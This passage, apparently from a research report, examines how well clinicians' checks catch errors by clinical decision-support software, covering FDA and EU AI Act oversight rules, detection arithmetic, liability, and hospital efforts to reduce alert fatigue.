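Trainees could be affected differently, because they may never acquire the skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office-type work in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling that they understood the material well when they had learned the least. This may not hold for medical training, but it would be a particular concern there, because inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and a trainee who feels competent has little reason to ask a senior colleague to check their work.

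## How much safety the clinician's check adds

Regulators in the United States and the European Union both count on clinicians to catch mistakes made by decision-support software. In the US, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device partly because a clinician can check its advice. In the EU, makers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them. Neither the US nor the EU rules specify what share of the software's errors the clinician has to catch, though that share largely determines how much protection the check gives.

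### The US test for exempt software

Congress created the US exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance, most recently revised on January 29, 2026. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four criteria, and software that meets all of them is not a medical device:

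- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation.

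FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by listing the data the software uses, explaining in plain language how they developed and tested it, and pointing out missing or unexpected data for the patient. Drug-interaction and allergy warnings can qualify. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram doesn't qualify if it doesn't show which parts of the record it used and which variables influenced its advice.

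Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. FDA holds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event within 24 hours.

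The evidence for this rule is limited, though the rule seems sensible. FDA cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, and the few experiments on clinicians under time pressure have not clearly found more automation bias. FDA has also moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still has not defined "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A software maker therefore can't easily tell whether a decision that can wait an hour, but not a day, counts as time-critical.

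A larger weakness is that the criterion requires the maker to enable clinicians to review the advice, but doesn't require clinicians to review it. Software whose reasoning takes two minutes to verify can pass even if no clinician ever spends that long on it. FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice, but it doesn't ask hospitals to find out whether clinicians do so at work.

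### Human oversight in the EU

In the EU's AI Act, human oversight is an additional duty and does not exempt software from other rules. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Hospitals also have duties, and *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, advises them to designate qualified staff with the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

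Article 14 also requires providers to enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard. Many of the medical students who prescribed with faulty alerts followed bad advice even though they knew the software was sometimes wrong, and so did many of the physicians in Pakistan, despite 20 hours of AI training. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no required rate for catching errors. It requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd.

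For most medical software, these duties apply from August 2, 2028. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product laws, and if an independent assessor must approve the product. Those laws include the medical device laws. In practice, the rule covers devices in roughly class IIa and above, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives decision-support software as an example. Most devices in the lowest-risk class are excluded, as are qualifying devices that hospitals build for their own use, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*.

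The earlier date, December 2, 2027, applies to a separate list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the act. That list includes emergency patient triage, so some triage software could face the earlier deadline. Both dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026.

Many hospitals may not notice a change in 2028, because the duties don't apply to systems already on the market unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal under which the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

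### Counting the errors that get through

Detection probability is the chance that a clinician notices and corrects a given error by the software. It determines how many errors get past the check:

Errors reaching patients = recommendations × error rate × (1 − detection probability)

The table applies this formula to 1,000 recommendations. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from any hospital. The last column assumes that clinicians wrongly reject 5% of the good recommendations.

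| Error rate | Detection probability | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 49 |
| 2% | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 49 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50 |

Software that makes a quarter as many errors leaves patients no safer if the share of errors clinicians catch falls from 80% to 20%. Suppose an upgrade cuts the number of errors from 20 to 5. A hospital that assumed its clinicians would still catch 80% of them would expect one error to get through, but four would, as many as before the upgrade.

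A fall in detection can offset only part of a large enough improvement in software accuracy. If software has an error rate of 2% and clinicians detect 80% of the errors, four errors per 1,000 recommendations reach patients. Software with an error rate below 0.4% would let fewer errors through, even if nobody checked it. In the experiments on wrong advice, clinicians and students avoided the error about 20% to 75% of the time. At those rates, between five and 16 of the 20 errors in the first row would have reached patients.

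The check can also do harm, because clinicians sometimes reject advice that was right. Leaving aside the time it takes, checking is worthwhile if

errors caught × harm from following bad advice > good advice rejected × harm from rejecting it

In the first row, clinicians catch 16 errors and reject 49 good recommendations, so the check is worthwhile only if following bad advice is at least about three times as harmful as rejecting good advice. In the last row, they catch one error and reject 50 good recommendations, so following bad advice has to be about 50 times as harmful.

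Both ratios are plausible in some settings. Rejecting a reminder about a flu vaccine does far less harm than giving 39 times the right dose of an antibiotic. But rejecting correct advice about sepsis can be as dangerous as following wrong advice about it, and in that case even the first ratio is too high. The assumed 5% isn't especially pessimistic, since the students in the prescribing experiment overrode 8% of correct alerts. But a clinician who rejects a good recommendation may choose something equally good, and then the patient loses nothing.

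### Do people miss errors because they are rare?

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better software is harder to supervise because people trust it more and notice fewer of its failures. Even if trust stayed the same, detection might fall because the failures would be rarer. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

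Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this on 14 specialist radiologists at a large teaching hospital in Boston. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the hospital's normal screening work. This raised the share of images with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where the share with cancer was 50%.

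| Setting | Share of images with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy images reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal screening | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. In normal screening, only one reader saw each image, so the 30% miss rate is based on just 50 cancers, 15 of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15 cancers, so at least some of the missed tumours were visible.

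The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and their decisions affected no patient. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more careful in the clinic because the patients were real, which would have made the difference between the settings smaller. But a clinic also has interruptions and a queue of other cases, and the study can't separate their effect from that of prevalence.

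Laboratory studies of volunteers who were not clinicians give cleaner evidence. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags held a target as when 50% did. One explanation is that searchers learn to stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked directly at the area around the tumour in more than a third of the cancers they missed.

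The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Evans and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which prevalence changed readers' confidence but not how well they told diseased images from healthy ones. That result fits the signal detection account, in which people raise their threshold and require stronger evidence before they report a rare target.

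The prevalence effect alone is too small to cancel the benefit of better software. In the Boston study, the miss rate was 2.5 times as high when cancers were about 50 times rarer. Out of 1,000 images, the radiologists would miss 60 of 500 cancers at the higher prevalence and three of ten at the lower one. If clinicians caught 88% of software errors at an error rate of 2% and 70% at 0.5%, the fourfold drop in errors would still cut the number reaching patients, but only from 2.4 to 1.5 per 1,000 recommendations.

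These figures apply to checking advice only if it is like searching an image. Targets in screening are similarly rare, at three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. But a pharmacist who compares a recommended dose with a patient's kidney function knows exactly where to look. None of these experiments varied how often decision-support software was wrong, so we don't know how much the error rate affects a clinician's check.

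### Does attention fade during a long session?

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had British servicemen watch for two hours as a pointer moved around a dial in small steps, and report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. If clinicians' detection of software errors fell by the same amount, from about 85% to 75%, they would miss five of every 20 errors instead of three.

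A large trial with clinicians casts doubt on whether this happens in medical screening. In England, two readers normally examine each woman's mammogram, often working through a batch in the same order. If both became less attentive towards the end, the same women would get two tired readers. Sian Taylor-Phillips and her team therefore had the second reader work through some batches in the opposite order, so that more women would have at least one fresh reader. The trial, published in 2016, covered about 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres. Readers found cancer in just under 0.9% of women whether or not the order was reversed.

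The readers' attention may still have faded, but any decline was too small, or varied too much between readers, for the new order to help. Reading mammograms also differs from Mackworth's task, in which an observer who looked away could miss the signal. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, and radiologists can slow down or take a break.

Most software recommendations wait for the clinician in the same way, so fading attention during a session probably matters less for them than you would expect from Mackworth's numbers. It could matter more when a clinician supervises continuous output, such as live markings during a colonoscopy. In interviews reported in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, participants worried that AI would create "vigilance dependencies", tasks that demand constant close attention from staff, such as cross-checking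 each area that the software highlights on a chest X-ray. The interviews didn't measure how quickly performance declines.

### Errors that fool both the software and the clinician

Detection can also fall because the remaining errors are harder to spot, even if clinicians are as careful as before. Suppose that of the 20 errors in the first row of the table, 15 are obvious and five are subtle. Clinicians catch all 15 obvious errors and one subtle one, so they detect 16 of 20, or 80%. If the software's maker then fixes the obvious errors, clinicians still catch one of the five that remain, and detection falls to 20%.

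In this example, the same four errors reach patients before and after the upgrade. The upgrade saves clinicians from correcting 15 obvious mistakes, but those mistakes never reached patients. Removing obvious mistakes could account for the entire fall from 80% to 20%, whereas the measured effects of prevalence and fading attention are much smaller. It is unclear how often real upgrades follow this pattern, because makers also fix subtle errors.

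The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues offers some evidence that software and clinicians tend to fail on the same questions. The physicians' first answers show what they would have done without CORA, the language-model system. The published counts imply the following pattern:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's first answer was also wrong, or wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 92 | 44 (48%) |
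| Right | 644 | 171 (27%) |

The physician and CORA were both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 if their mistakes had been unrelated. A few especially hard questions could explain much of the difference, since each physician answered only 16. But hard questions are the cases where a hospital would most want an independent check.

Safety therefore can't be estimated by multiplying the software's error rate by the clinician's usual error rate. In this experiment, that would give 12.5% × 29%, or 3.7% of decisions, but both were wrong in 6.0%. The formula for errors reaching patients avoids this problem only if the detection probability comes from cases in which the software was wrong, not from the clinician's general accuracy. A detection probability measured on an old version of the software may not apply to a new one.

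Software and clinicians can also make the same error because they use the same faulty data. If a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds and the record stores it as kilograms, the software calculates more than twice the right dose. A pharmacist who recalculates from the recorded weight gets the same answer and approves it. Garcia's barcode scan failed similarly because it relied on the wrong order. The pharmacist's check is independent only if it uses information that the software did not, such as the patient's appearance or a second measurement.

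FDA's criterion doesn't guarantee that kind of independence. Even if the maker fully discloses the inputs and logic behind a recommendation, and the clinician confirms that the advice follows from them, both can still miss a false input. FDA recommends that software point out missing or unexpected values, which would help if the false weight is implausible for the patient, but not if it looks normal.

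### How long the checks take

Making 1,000 checks takes eight hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, but 50 minutes at three seconds each. Three seconds is realistic for some alerts, since clinicians at Duke closed two-thirds of interruptive inpatient alerts faster than that. But three seconds is not enough time to open a chart and compare the advice with the patient's test results.

The time spent per error caught depends heavily on how good the software is. With 30-second checks, an error rate of 2% and 80% detection, clinicians spend about 31 minutes for each of the 16 errors they catch. With an error rate of 0.5% and 20% detection, they spend the whole eight hours and 20 minutes to catch one error. A manager who looked only at the second result could reasonably conclude that the time would do more good elsewhere, unless the error was very serious.

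Shorter checks save time but are likely to catch fewer errors. Suppose clinicians catch 80% of errors with 30-second checks and 20% with three-second checks. The longer checks add seven and a half hours of work per 1,000 recommendations. At an error rate of 2%, they prevent 12 more errors, or one for about every 37 minutes of extra work. At 0.5%, they prevent three more, or one for every two and a half hours. The detection figures are again illustrative, and nobody can set a sensible review time without measuring how detection changes with it.

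The FDA's guidance rules out software for decisions too urgent for a clinician to review, but not software that produces more non-urgent recommendations than a clinician can review in a shift. A doctor may have all day to decide whether a patient needs a different blood-pressure drug but only a few seconds to review the software's recommendation, because there are 60 others.

*Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a paper on AI tools that write clinical notes, proposes that clinicians have a "finite verification budget". It argues that a tool loses its legitimacy in the hospital when checking and correcting its output takes more mental effort than clinicians have available. This budget is a concept that has not been measured. The paper also assumes that clinicians will object to an impossible amount of checking. They may instead keep approving the output faster, until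 they catch almost no errors even though the hospital's records show that a clinician reviewed every recommendation.

### Who is responsible when the check fails?

According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, when software only advises, the physician may be held responsible because they make the final decision and should have verified the advice. Hospitals may share liability if they deploy unsafe tools, train staff badly or fail to arrange proper oversight, and developers can be liable for flawed software. The paper calls for guidance on how to divide responsibility fairly among them.

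There is a good case for holding clinicians responsible. They have the training and legal authority to decide, and they can examine the patient, ask another question or call a colleague, which the software's maker cannot do from a distance. Clinicians who knew they would not be blamed for the software's errors would have less reason to check it. Patients also want a doctor to oversee the software, and that oversight would mean little if the doctor never had to answer for it. The argument is strongest when a clinician had time, saw a clear warning or an absurd instruction, and did nothing.

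The objection is that clinicians often take the blame for conditions they do not control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame and protects the people who designed or bought the system. A nurse doesn't set the alert threshold, choose the software, decide how many patients to cover or write the rule that puts 39 tablets on the screen. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility* applies the same term to clinicians who check AI-written notes, and describes the checking as a second shift of managing liability.

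Regulation can make this worse. The US FDA doesn't review exempt decision-support software as a device before hospitals use it, partly because a clinician can review its advice. The clinician's check then replaces some of the FDA's scrutiny, but the clinician gets no extra time to do it.

Failed checks are also hard to judge fairly in hindsight. An expert who reviews a missed cancer for a lawsuit knows that the image probably contains one, just as the laboratory readers in Boston knew that cancers were common in their set. All six of those readers found seven cancers that their group had missed in normal screening. An expert witness could find the same tumours easily and conclude that the original radiologist was careless, even though a careful radiologist might also have missed them during an ordinary day's work. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers on earlier mammograms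 range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewers know about the later diagnosis.

It would be fairer to compare the clinician with competent colleagues who had the same information, the same workload and no knowledge of the outcome. If nearly all of them would have caught the error, the clinician should have to explain missing it. If only 20% would have caught it, punishing the clinician who happened to be on duty would do little to protect the next patient. In that case, most of the responsibility should lie with the hospital, which controls the workload, and the software's maker, which controls the error rate. Few hospitals could make this comparison today, because they would need to know how likely their staff's checks are to catch an error.

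## Fewer alerts and less work

A hospital can make clinicians more likely to read useful alerts by showing them fewer useless ones or by reducing their other work. Several hospitals have cut their alerts substantially, but there is much less evidence that clinicians then respond better to the remaining alerts, and very little that patients are safer.

Few trials of decision support examine alert fatigue. The preprint *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials. Only 14 measured alert fatigue or asked users about it, and only six mentioned whether the hospital had other decision support in use. In 60 trials, the main outcome was purely a process measure, such as whether a doctor placed an order. Such a trial can show that a new alert works without showing how much attention it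 takes away from other alerts.

### What a cut can lose

Any method that removes alerts can remove useful ones too. Suppose clinicians receive 100 useful alerts a week among many useless ones, and act on 50 of them. The hospital removes most of the useless alerts, and ten useful ones go with them. Clinicians now have to act on 50 of the remaining 90, or 56%, just to catch as many dangers as before. In general, the cut pays off only if

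new response rate to useful alerts > old response rate ÷ (1 − share of useful alerts lost)

If the cut removes 30 of the useful alerts, the response rate has to rise from 50% to 71%. The formula weights all useful alerts equally, so it understates the loss if one of the missing alerts would have warned of a lethal dose. A study that reports only how many alerts were removed doesn't provide either of the numbers required to use the formula.

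Too few alerts can also create work. One junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues complained of needing six clicks to find one answer, and wanted an alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

### Retiring alerts and limiting repeats

A few alerts often produce most of the interruptions. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) describes a project at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio. The hospital had nearly 170 interruptive alerts aimed at doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 25 of them made up 90% of the volume. The team worked on those 25. By October 2018, interruptive alerts had fallen 39%, from 7,250 a week to 4,400. Alerts per 1,000 hours logged in to the record also fell by more than 35%, so a change in staffing or working hours doesn't explain the result.

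The list of 25 begins with three record-keeping alerts, which prompted clinicians to review the patient's tobacco history, sign the admission order and reconcile the home medicines. The team switched off the tobacco alert completely because clinicians seldom accepted it. Clinicians went on reviewing tobacco history just as often. This is good evidence that the hospital lost nothing by retiring the alert, and other hospitals could run the same test on any alert for a task that can be counted in the record.

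Changes to the admission-order alert were less clearly successful. The team stopped it from reappearing for an hour after it was shown, let consulting physicians dismiss it permanently, and simplified its appearance. The share of orders signed within 24 hours then fell slightly. Some of the repeat alerts may have been useful, although a late signature is a regulatory problem and doesn't necessarily affect the patient.

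Another alert appeared several hundred times for a single patient. It would have stopped if a nurse had made a particular entry in the record, but the doctors could not learn this from the alert. A limit on repeats would have prevented most of these interruptions, but the entry would still have been missing.

Suppressing repeat alerts makes sense when a clinician has already considered the warning and nothing has changed. It is riskier when the patient's condition can change during the suppression period. A doctor may reasonably dismiss a kidney warning in the morning, but a worse blood test that afternoon is a reason to reconsider it. For alerts like this, the software should lift the suppression when the relevant data change, even if the set period hasn't ended.

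Chaparro and colleagues changed many things at once, so they can't tell which helped most. They also did not check whether the remaining alerts were correct. They point out that making alerts easier to accept could lead clinicians to follow more of the wrong ones, which would replace one of the failures in the Garcia case with the other.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee turned alert review into a competition called Clickbusters. McCoy (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, reports that participants reviewed 84 alerts in two three-month rounds. They examined the data and clinical evidence for each alert, discussed possible changes with the people affected, and tested the changes before release. Weekly alerts fell by more than 70,000, or 15.43%. Before the programme, only about 9% of Vanderbilt's alerts interrupted clinicians, so the fall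 in the total doesn't show how much interruptions fell.

Such reviews need a deadline and someone responsible for them, because hospitals are slow to retire alerts on their own. A committee member at the Boston hospital told Khan and Schnipper that opinion there leans towards "over alerting is better than under alerting". Changing an alert there could take months of committee meetings, and an information-systems employee admitted that the hospital had fallen behind on reviewing existing alerts. New alerts are relatively cheap to create. Khan and Schnipper cite a study that put the cost of creating a drug alert at about $252 to $518, plus 10% to 20% of that each year for maintenance, not counting clinicians' time and attention.

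### Severity and patient context

Tiering, which means ranking alerts by severity, lets a hospital interrupt clinicians only for the most dangerous problems. Less serious warnings become passive notices or disappear. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies of drug-safety alerts. They cite an earlier study in which tiering raised compliance, but in their own comparison tiering did not appear to increase the share of alerts that prescribers accepted.

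One reason may be that an interaction can be severe but unlikely. Prescribers in Leuven overrode most of the hospital's very severe interaction alerts, often because they were replacing one blood thinner with another. Clinicians will learn to distrust a tier that contains many false alarms, even if its colour signals high risk. Ranking by severity also hides some real dangers, because a moderate interaction can still injure a frail patient.

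Software can use a patient's laboratory results to adjust how prominent an alert is. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* gives the example of an ACE inhibitor, a blood-pressure drug, prescribed with a potassium supplement. Together they can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The software looks up the patient's last potassium result and makes the alert more prominent if the result was abnormal and less prominent if it was normal.

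This kind of context raises d′, so it can reduce false alarms without missing more dangers, provided the data are recent. A normal potassium result from last spring doesn't show that a new prescription is safe, so the rule should limit how old the result can be and give a full warning when there is no result.

At St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, a team led by Calvin Daniels sorted drug-interaction alerts by drug class, suppressed some and made others depend on the patient's circumstances, according to HealthDay (2019). An advisory group from several professions guided the work. The review *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* reports that interruptive interaction alerts fell by 40% for all clinicians. This figure doesn't measure whether prescribers dealt with the remaining alerts more carefully.

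### Sending the alert to someone who can act

Tailoring by role means giving an alert only to people who can act on it. At the Ohio children's hospital, radiologists and pathologists received alerts because the record system classed them as physicians, although they often couldn't carry out the advice. Another alert conflicted with the way a handful of clinicians in one specialty worked, and they received nearly half of all its showings. The team also found that some alerts had never reached fellows because the person who built them had left that role off the list.

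Some tasks could move to another profession. A clinician in Boston asked Khan and Schnipper why a doctor had to respond to an alert about ordering antiseptic wipes for a patient with a central line (a tube into a large vein), when a nurse could order them.

Tailoring alerts to clinicians' roles was the only design change that appeared to raise acceptance in the review by Hussain and colleagues. Their main comparison used 22 studies in which researchers checked patients' charts to see whether prescribers had changed the order. Prescribers accepted 38.67% of the alerts that interrupted them and 61.57% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Four of the seven alternatives to interruptive alerts sent the alert to a pharmacist, who could then speak to the prescriber. The others delivered advice by fax or mail, or provided a review only when the prescriber asked for one.

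Hussain and colleagues suggest that prescribers accept more warnings from pharmacists because pharmacists are more polite than pop-ups, leave prescribers free to concentrate on the patient, and filter out irrelevant warnings. If filtering is the main reason, the difference in acceptance exaggerates the benefit. Suppose a prescriber accepts 12 of 100 alerts, all 12 of them correct. If a pharmacist read the same 100 alerts and passed on 20, and the prescriber accepted the same 12, the acceptance rate would rise from 12% to 60%. Patients would be no safer, although the prescriber would have 80 fewer interruptions.

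The pharmacist would still have had all 100 alerts. Moving alerts to another profession helps only if that profession has time for them. In the Garcia case, the pharmacist dismissed a dose warning just as the resident had. The seven alternatives also covered different drugs and hospitals from the 15 interruptive systems, so the comparison is not an experiment.

The way researchers count acceptance can by itself produce an apparent improvement. Some count only clicks inside the alert box, while others also look for changes the prescriber made afterwards. Three studies in the review did both.

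| Study, as cited by Hussain and colleagues | Acceptance by clicks | Acceptance by later changes to the order as well |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and others | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and others | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and others | 18% | 47% |

Adding a "reduce dose" button to an alert could therefore raise its acceptance, as measured by clicks, even if prescribers make the same changes as before. The wider count has the opposite weakness, because it includes changes that prescribers would have made without the alert. Hussain and colleagues did not count a promise to monitor the patient as acceptance. They cite Slight's team, who found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where prescribers had promised it.

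### Replacing interruptions with passive prompts

The best example of fewer alerts and better responses comes from the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York State. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes an alert that opened with the patient's chart and prompted clinicians to order infection precautions for possible COVID. It appeared 8,206 times a week, more than any other interruptive alert in the health system, but clinicians ordered the right precautions for only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms.

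The team first added a button for clinicians who were not on the patient's care team, but pressing it did not silence the alert, which returned when they opened the chart again. The number of alerts rose. Next, the team required two symptoms instead of one to trigger the alert. The number of alerts fell, and the share of patients with precautions fell to 14%.

In March 2023 the team replaced the alert in hospital wards, emergency departments and urgent care with a passive panel. When a doctor ordered a COVID test and marked the patient as symptomatic, the software added the precautions to the same order. The share of patients with precautions rose to 61%, and interruptive alerts fell to 1,449 a week. Most of the remaining alerts presumably came from the outpatient clinics, which still used the old version. On average, clinicians went from ordering precautions about 20 minutes after the test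 to ordering them about a minute before it.

The panel probably worked because it appeared when the doctor was already thinking about COVID and it prepared the order. Making the original alert passive without those changes might have achieved nothing. The measure favoured the panel, since it counted only patients whose doctors had ordered a test and marked them as symptomatic, which was when the panel appeared. The hospital had no comparison group and did not report whether fewer people caught COVID. Even so, a rise from 14% to 61% right after the change is hard to explain by chance.

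Changing an alert's format doesn't always help. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* (Douthit, Musser and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 weeks before and after Duke moved one advisory into Storyboard, a panel in the Epic record. The study's measure of alert fatigue increased after the move.

A randomised trial suggests that an alert's design can matter more than how often it appears. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a commercial alert recommending beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, with a version designed for the clinicians who would use it. The redesigned alert appeared 106 times and the commercial one 59 times. Clinicians engaged with the redesigned alert, rather than dismissing it outright, 62.3% of the time, compared with about 29% for the commercial one. They prescribed a beta-blocker after 15 of the redesigned alerts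 and none of the commercial ones.

Anyone who judged this trial by alert volume would have picked the worse alert. The numbers are small, and a prescription is only a step towards better health, but the trial measured what clinicians did for the patient. The Ohio, Vanderbilt and Memphis projects are mainly evidence that a hospital can reduce the number of alerts, while the Rochester project and the beta-blocker trial are evidence that clinicians can respond better to them. None of the five found a reduction in injuries or deaths.

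### Filters that predict overrides

A machine-learning filter hides some of the alerts that existing rules generate, without changing the rules. Developers train it on past alerts, each labelled with what the clinician did, usually recorded as "overridden" or "accepted". The inputs can include the drug and dose, the patient's age and laboratory results, the clinician's role, and how clinicians responded to similar alerts. For each new alert, the filter estimates the probability that the clinician will override it, and hides the alert if that probability exceeds a threshold.

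Suppose the threshold is 95% and the filter hides 5,000 of 10,000 alerts. If the hidden alerts have an average predicted override rate of 98% and the predictions are accurate, clinicians would have accepted about 100 of them. A higher threshold would hide fewer alerts that clinicians would have accepted, but it would leave more interruptions. In 2022, Siru Liu and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on past medication alerts from University of Utah Health and estimated that it could have removed roughly half of them.

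A filter trained on overrides learns to hide the kinds of alerts that clinicians override, but clinicians sometimes override useful alerts. At the rates in the small sample from Seoul, 700 of every 10,000 alerts would be useful, and clinicians would override 375 of those. The training data would then include all 375 as examples of alerts to hide.

A filter that correctly predicted every override would hide all 375 of those alerts and still get a perfect score in its developers' tests. It would fail exactly when clinicians most need the warning. The 325 useful alerts it kept would be the ones clinicians were already acting on.

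The error can also grow. If clinicians become fatigued and override more alerts, a filter retrained on their recent behaviour will hide more of them. Nobody responds to a hidden alert, so the record contains no new evidence that hiding it was a mistake.

Developers could reduce the problem by training the filter on reviewers' verdicts instead of clicks, although reviewers would have to read thousands of charts to find enough useful alerts. They could also keep showing a small random sample of the alerts that the filter would hide, and have reviewers examine those. A hospital could exempt the most dangerous warnings from filtering. These precautions all make the filter more work to build or run, and some bring back a few of the interruptions it was meant to remove.

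Another approach is to use language models, which can process an alert's rules and the comments clinicians type when they override it. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), Vanderbilt researchers compared ChatGPT's and human reviewers' suggestions for improving seven alerts from the Clickbusters programme. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) used a language model to summarise clinicians' comments about overrides.

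Comments are more informative than clicks because they can explain an override. A comment such as "patient already vaccinated" suggests a missing record, though others, such as "too busy", don't show whether the alert was right. The Ohio team found several faults by reading comments, but this took a lot of time. It later added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to its alerts and received 127 responses in six months, 89 of them critical. One result was that emergency doctors stopped receiving an alert meant for ward doctors.

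A language model could make that reading much faster, but it could also suggest a plausible exclusion that silences a correct warning. The hospital in Boston runs new alerts in "silent mode" for up to a month, collecting data before clinicians see them. It could test a proposed exclusion the same way, by listing the alerts that would disappear and having a pharmacist check those patients' charts. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in the 2023 and 2024 studies. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation from 2025 or 2026 of whether alerts revised by a language model improve clinicians' responses or patients' health.

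### Staffing and protected time

Alerts take up little of most clinicians' day, so a hospital that wants clinicians to check alerts carefully may do better by reducing their other work. The Veterans Health Administration's programme to cut inbox notifications had no detectable effect on burnout, and some clinicians at one of its hospitals said their main problem was too little protected time to deal with the messages.

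Protected time is a period in the schedule with no appointments, set aside for work such as answering messages and reviewing results. If ten clinicians each get 30 minutes a day, the hospital loses five hours of appointment time daily and has to hire someone or see fewer patients. If it does neither, clinicians will have to fit the same appointments into less time, and the pressure on them will move to another part of the day rather than fall.

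With inbox support, a nurse, pharmacist or assistant handles refill requests, forms and routine questions before they reach the doctor. This approach fits the finding from Rhode Island that burnout was more common among clinicians with many patient call messages. But messages that look routine sometimes contain a warning sign, so the person who sorts them needs enough training and time to notice it.

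Most of the direct evidence on staffing concerns paperwork. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes the use of human scribes, who write notes for the doctor, at two academic emergency departments with a combined 100,000 visits a year. Time spent documenting fell by 36%. The Philadelphia nurses with fewer patients answered bedside alarms faster, but that comparison wasn't an experiment.

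No trial appears to have tested whether protected time, inbox support or more staff makes clinicians respond better to decision-support alerts. A hospital could test protected time by introducing it in one department after another, in random order, and having reviewers measure how many useful alerts clinicians act on. The lack of trials is no reason to think these measures work less well than software, since software vendors have a reason to seek evidence for their products and protected time has no vendor.

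### Trials of AI note-writing software

AI note-writing software, often sold as an "ambient scribe", records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. It could leave clinicians with more time and energy to read alerts, though it doesn't reduce how many they get.

The early study *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians at six US health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so some of that fall could be due to clinicians' hopes for the new software or to a quieter month.

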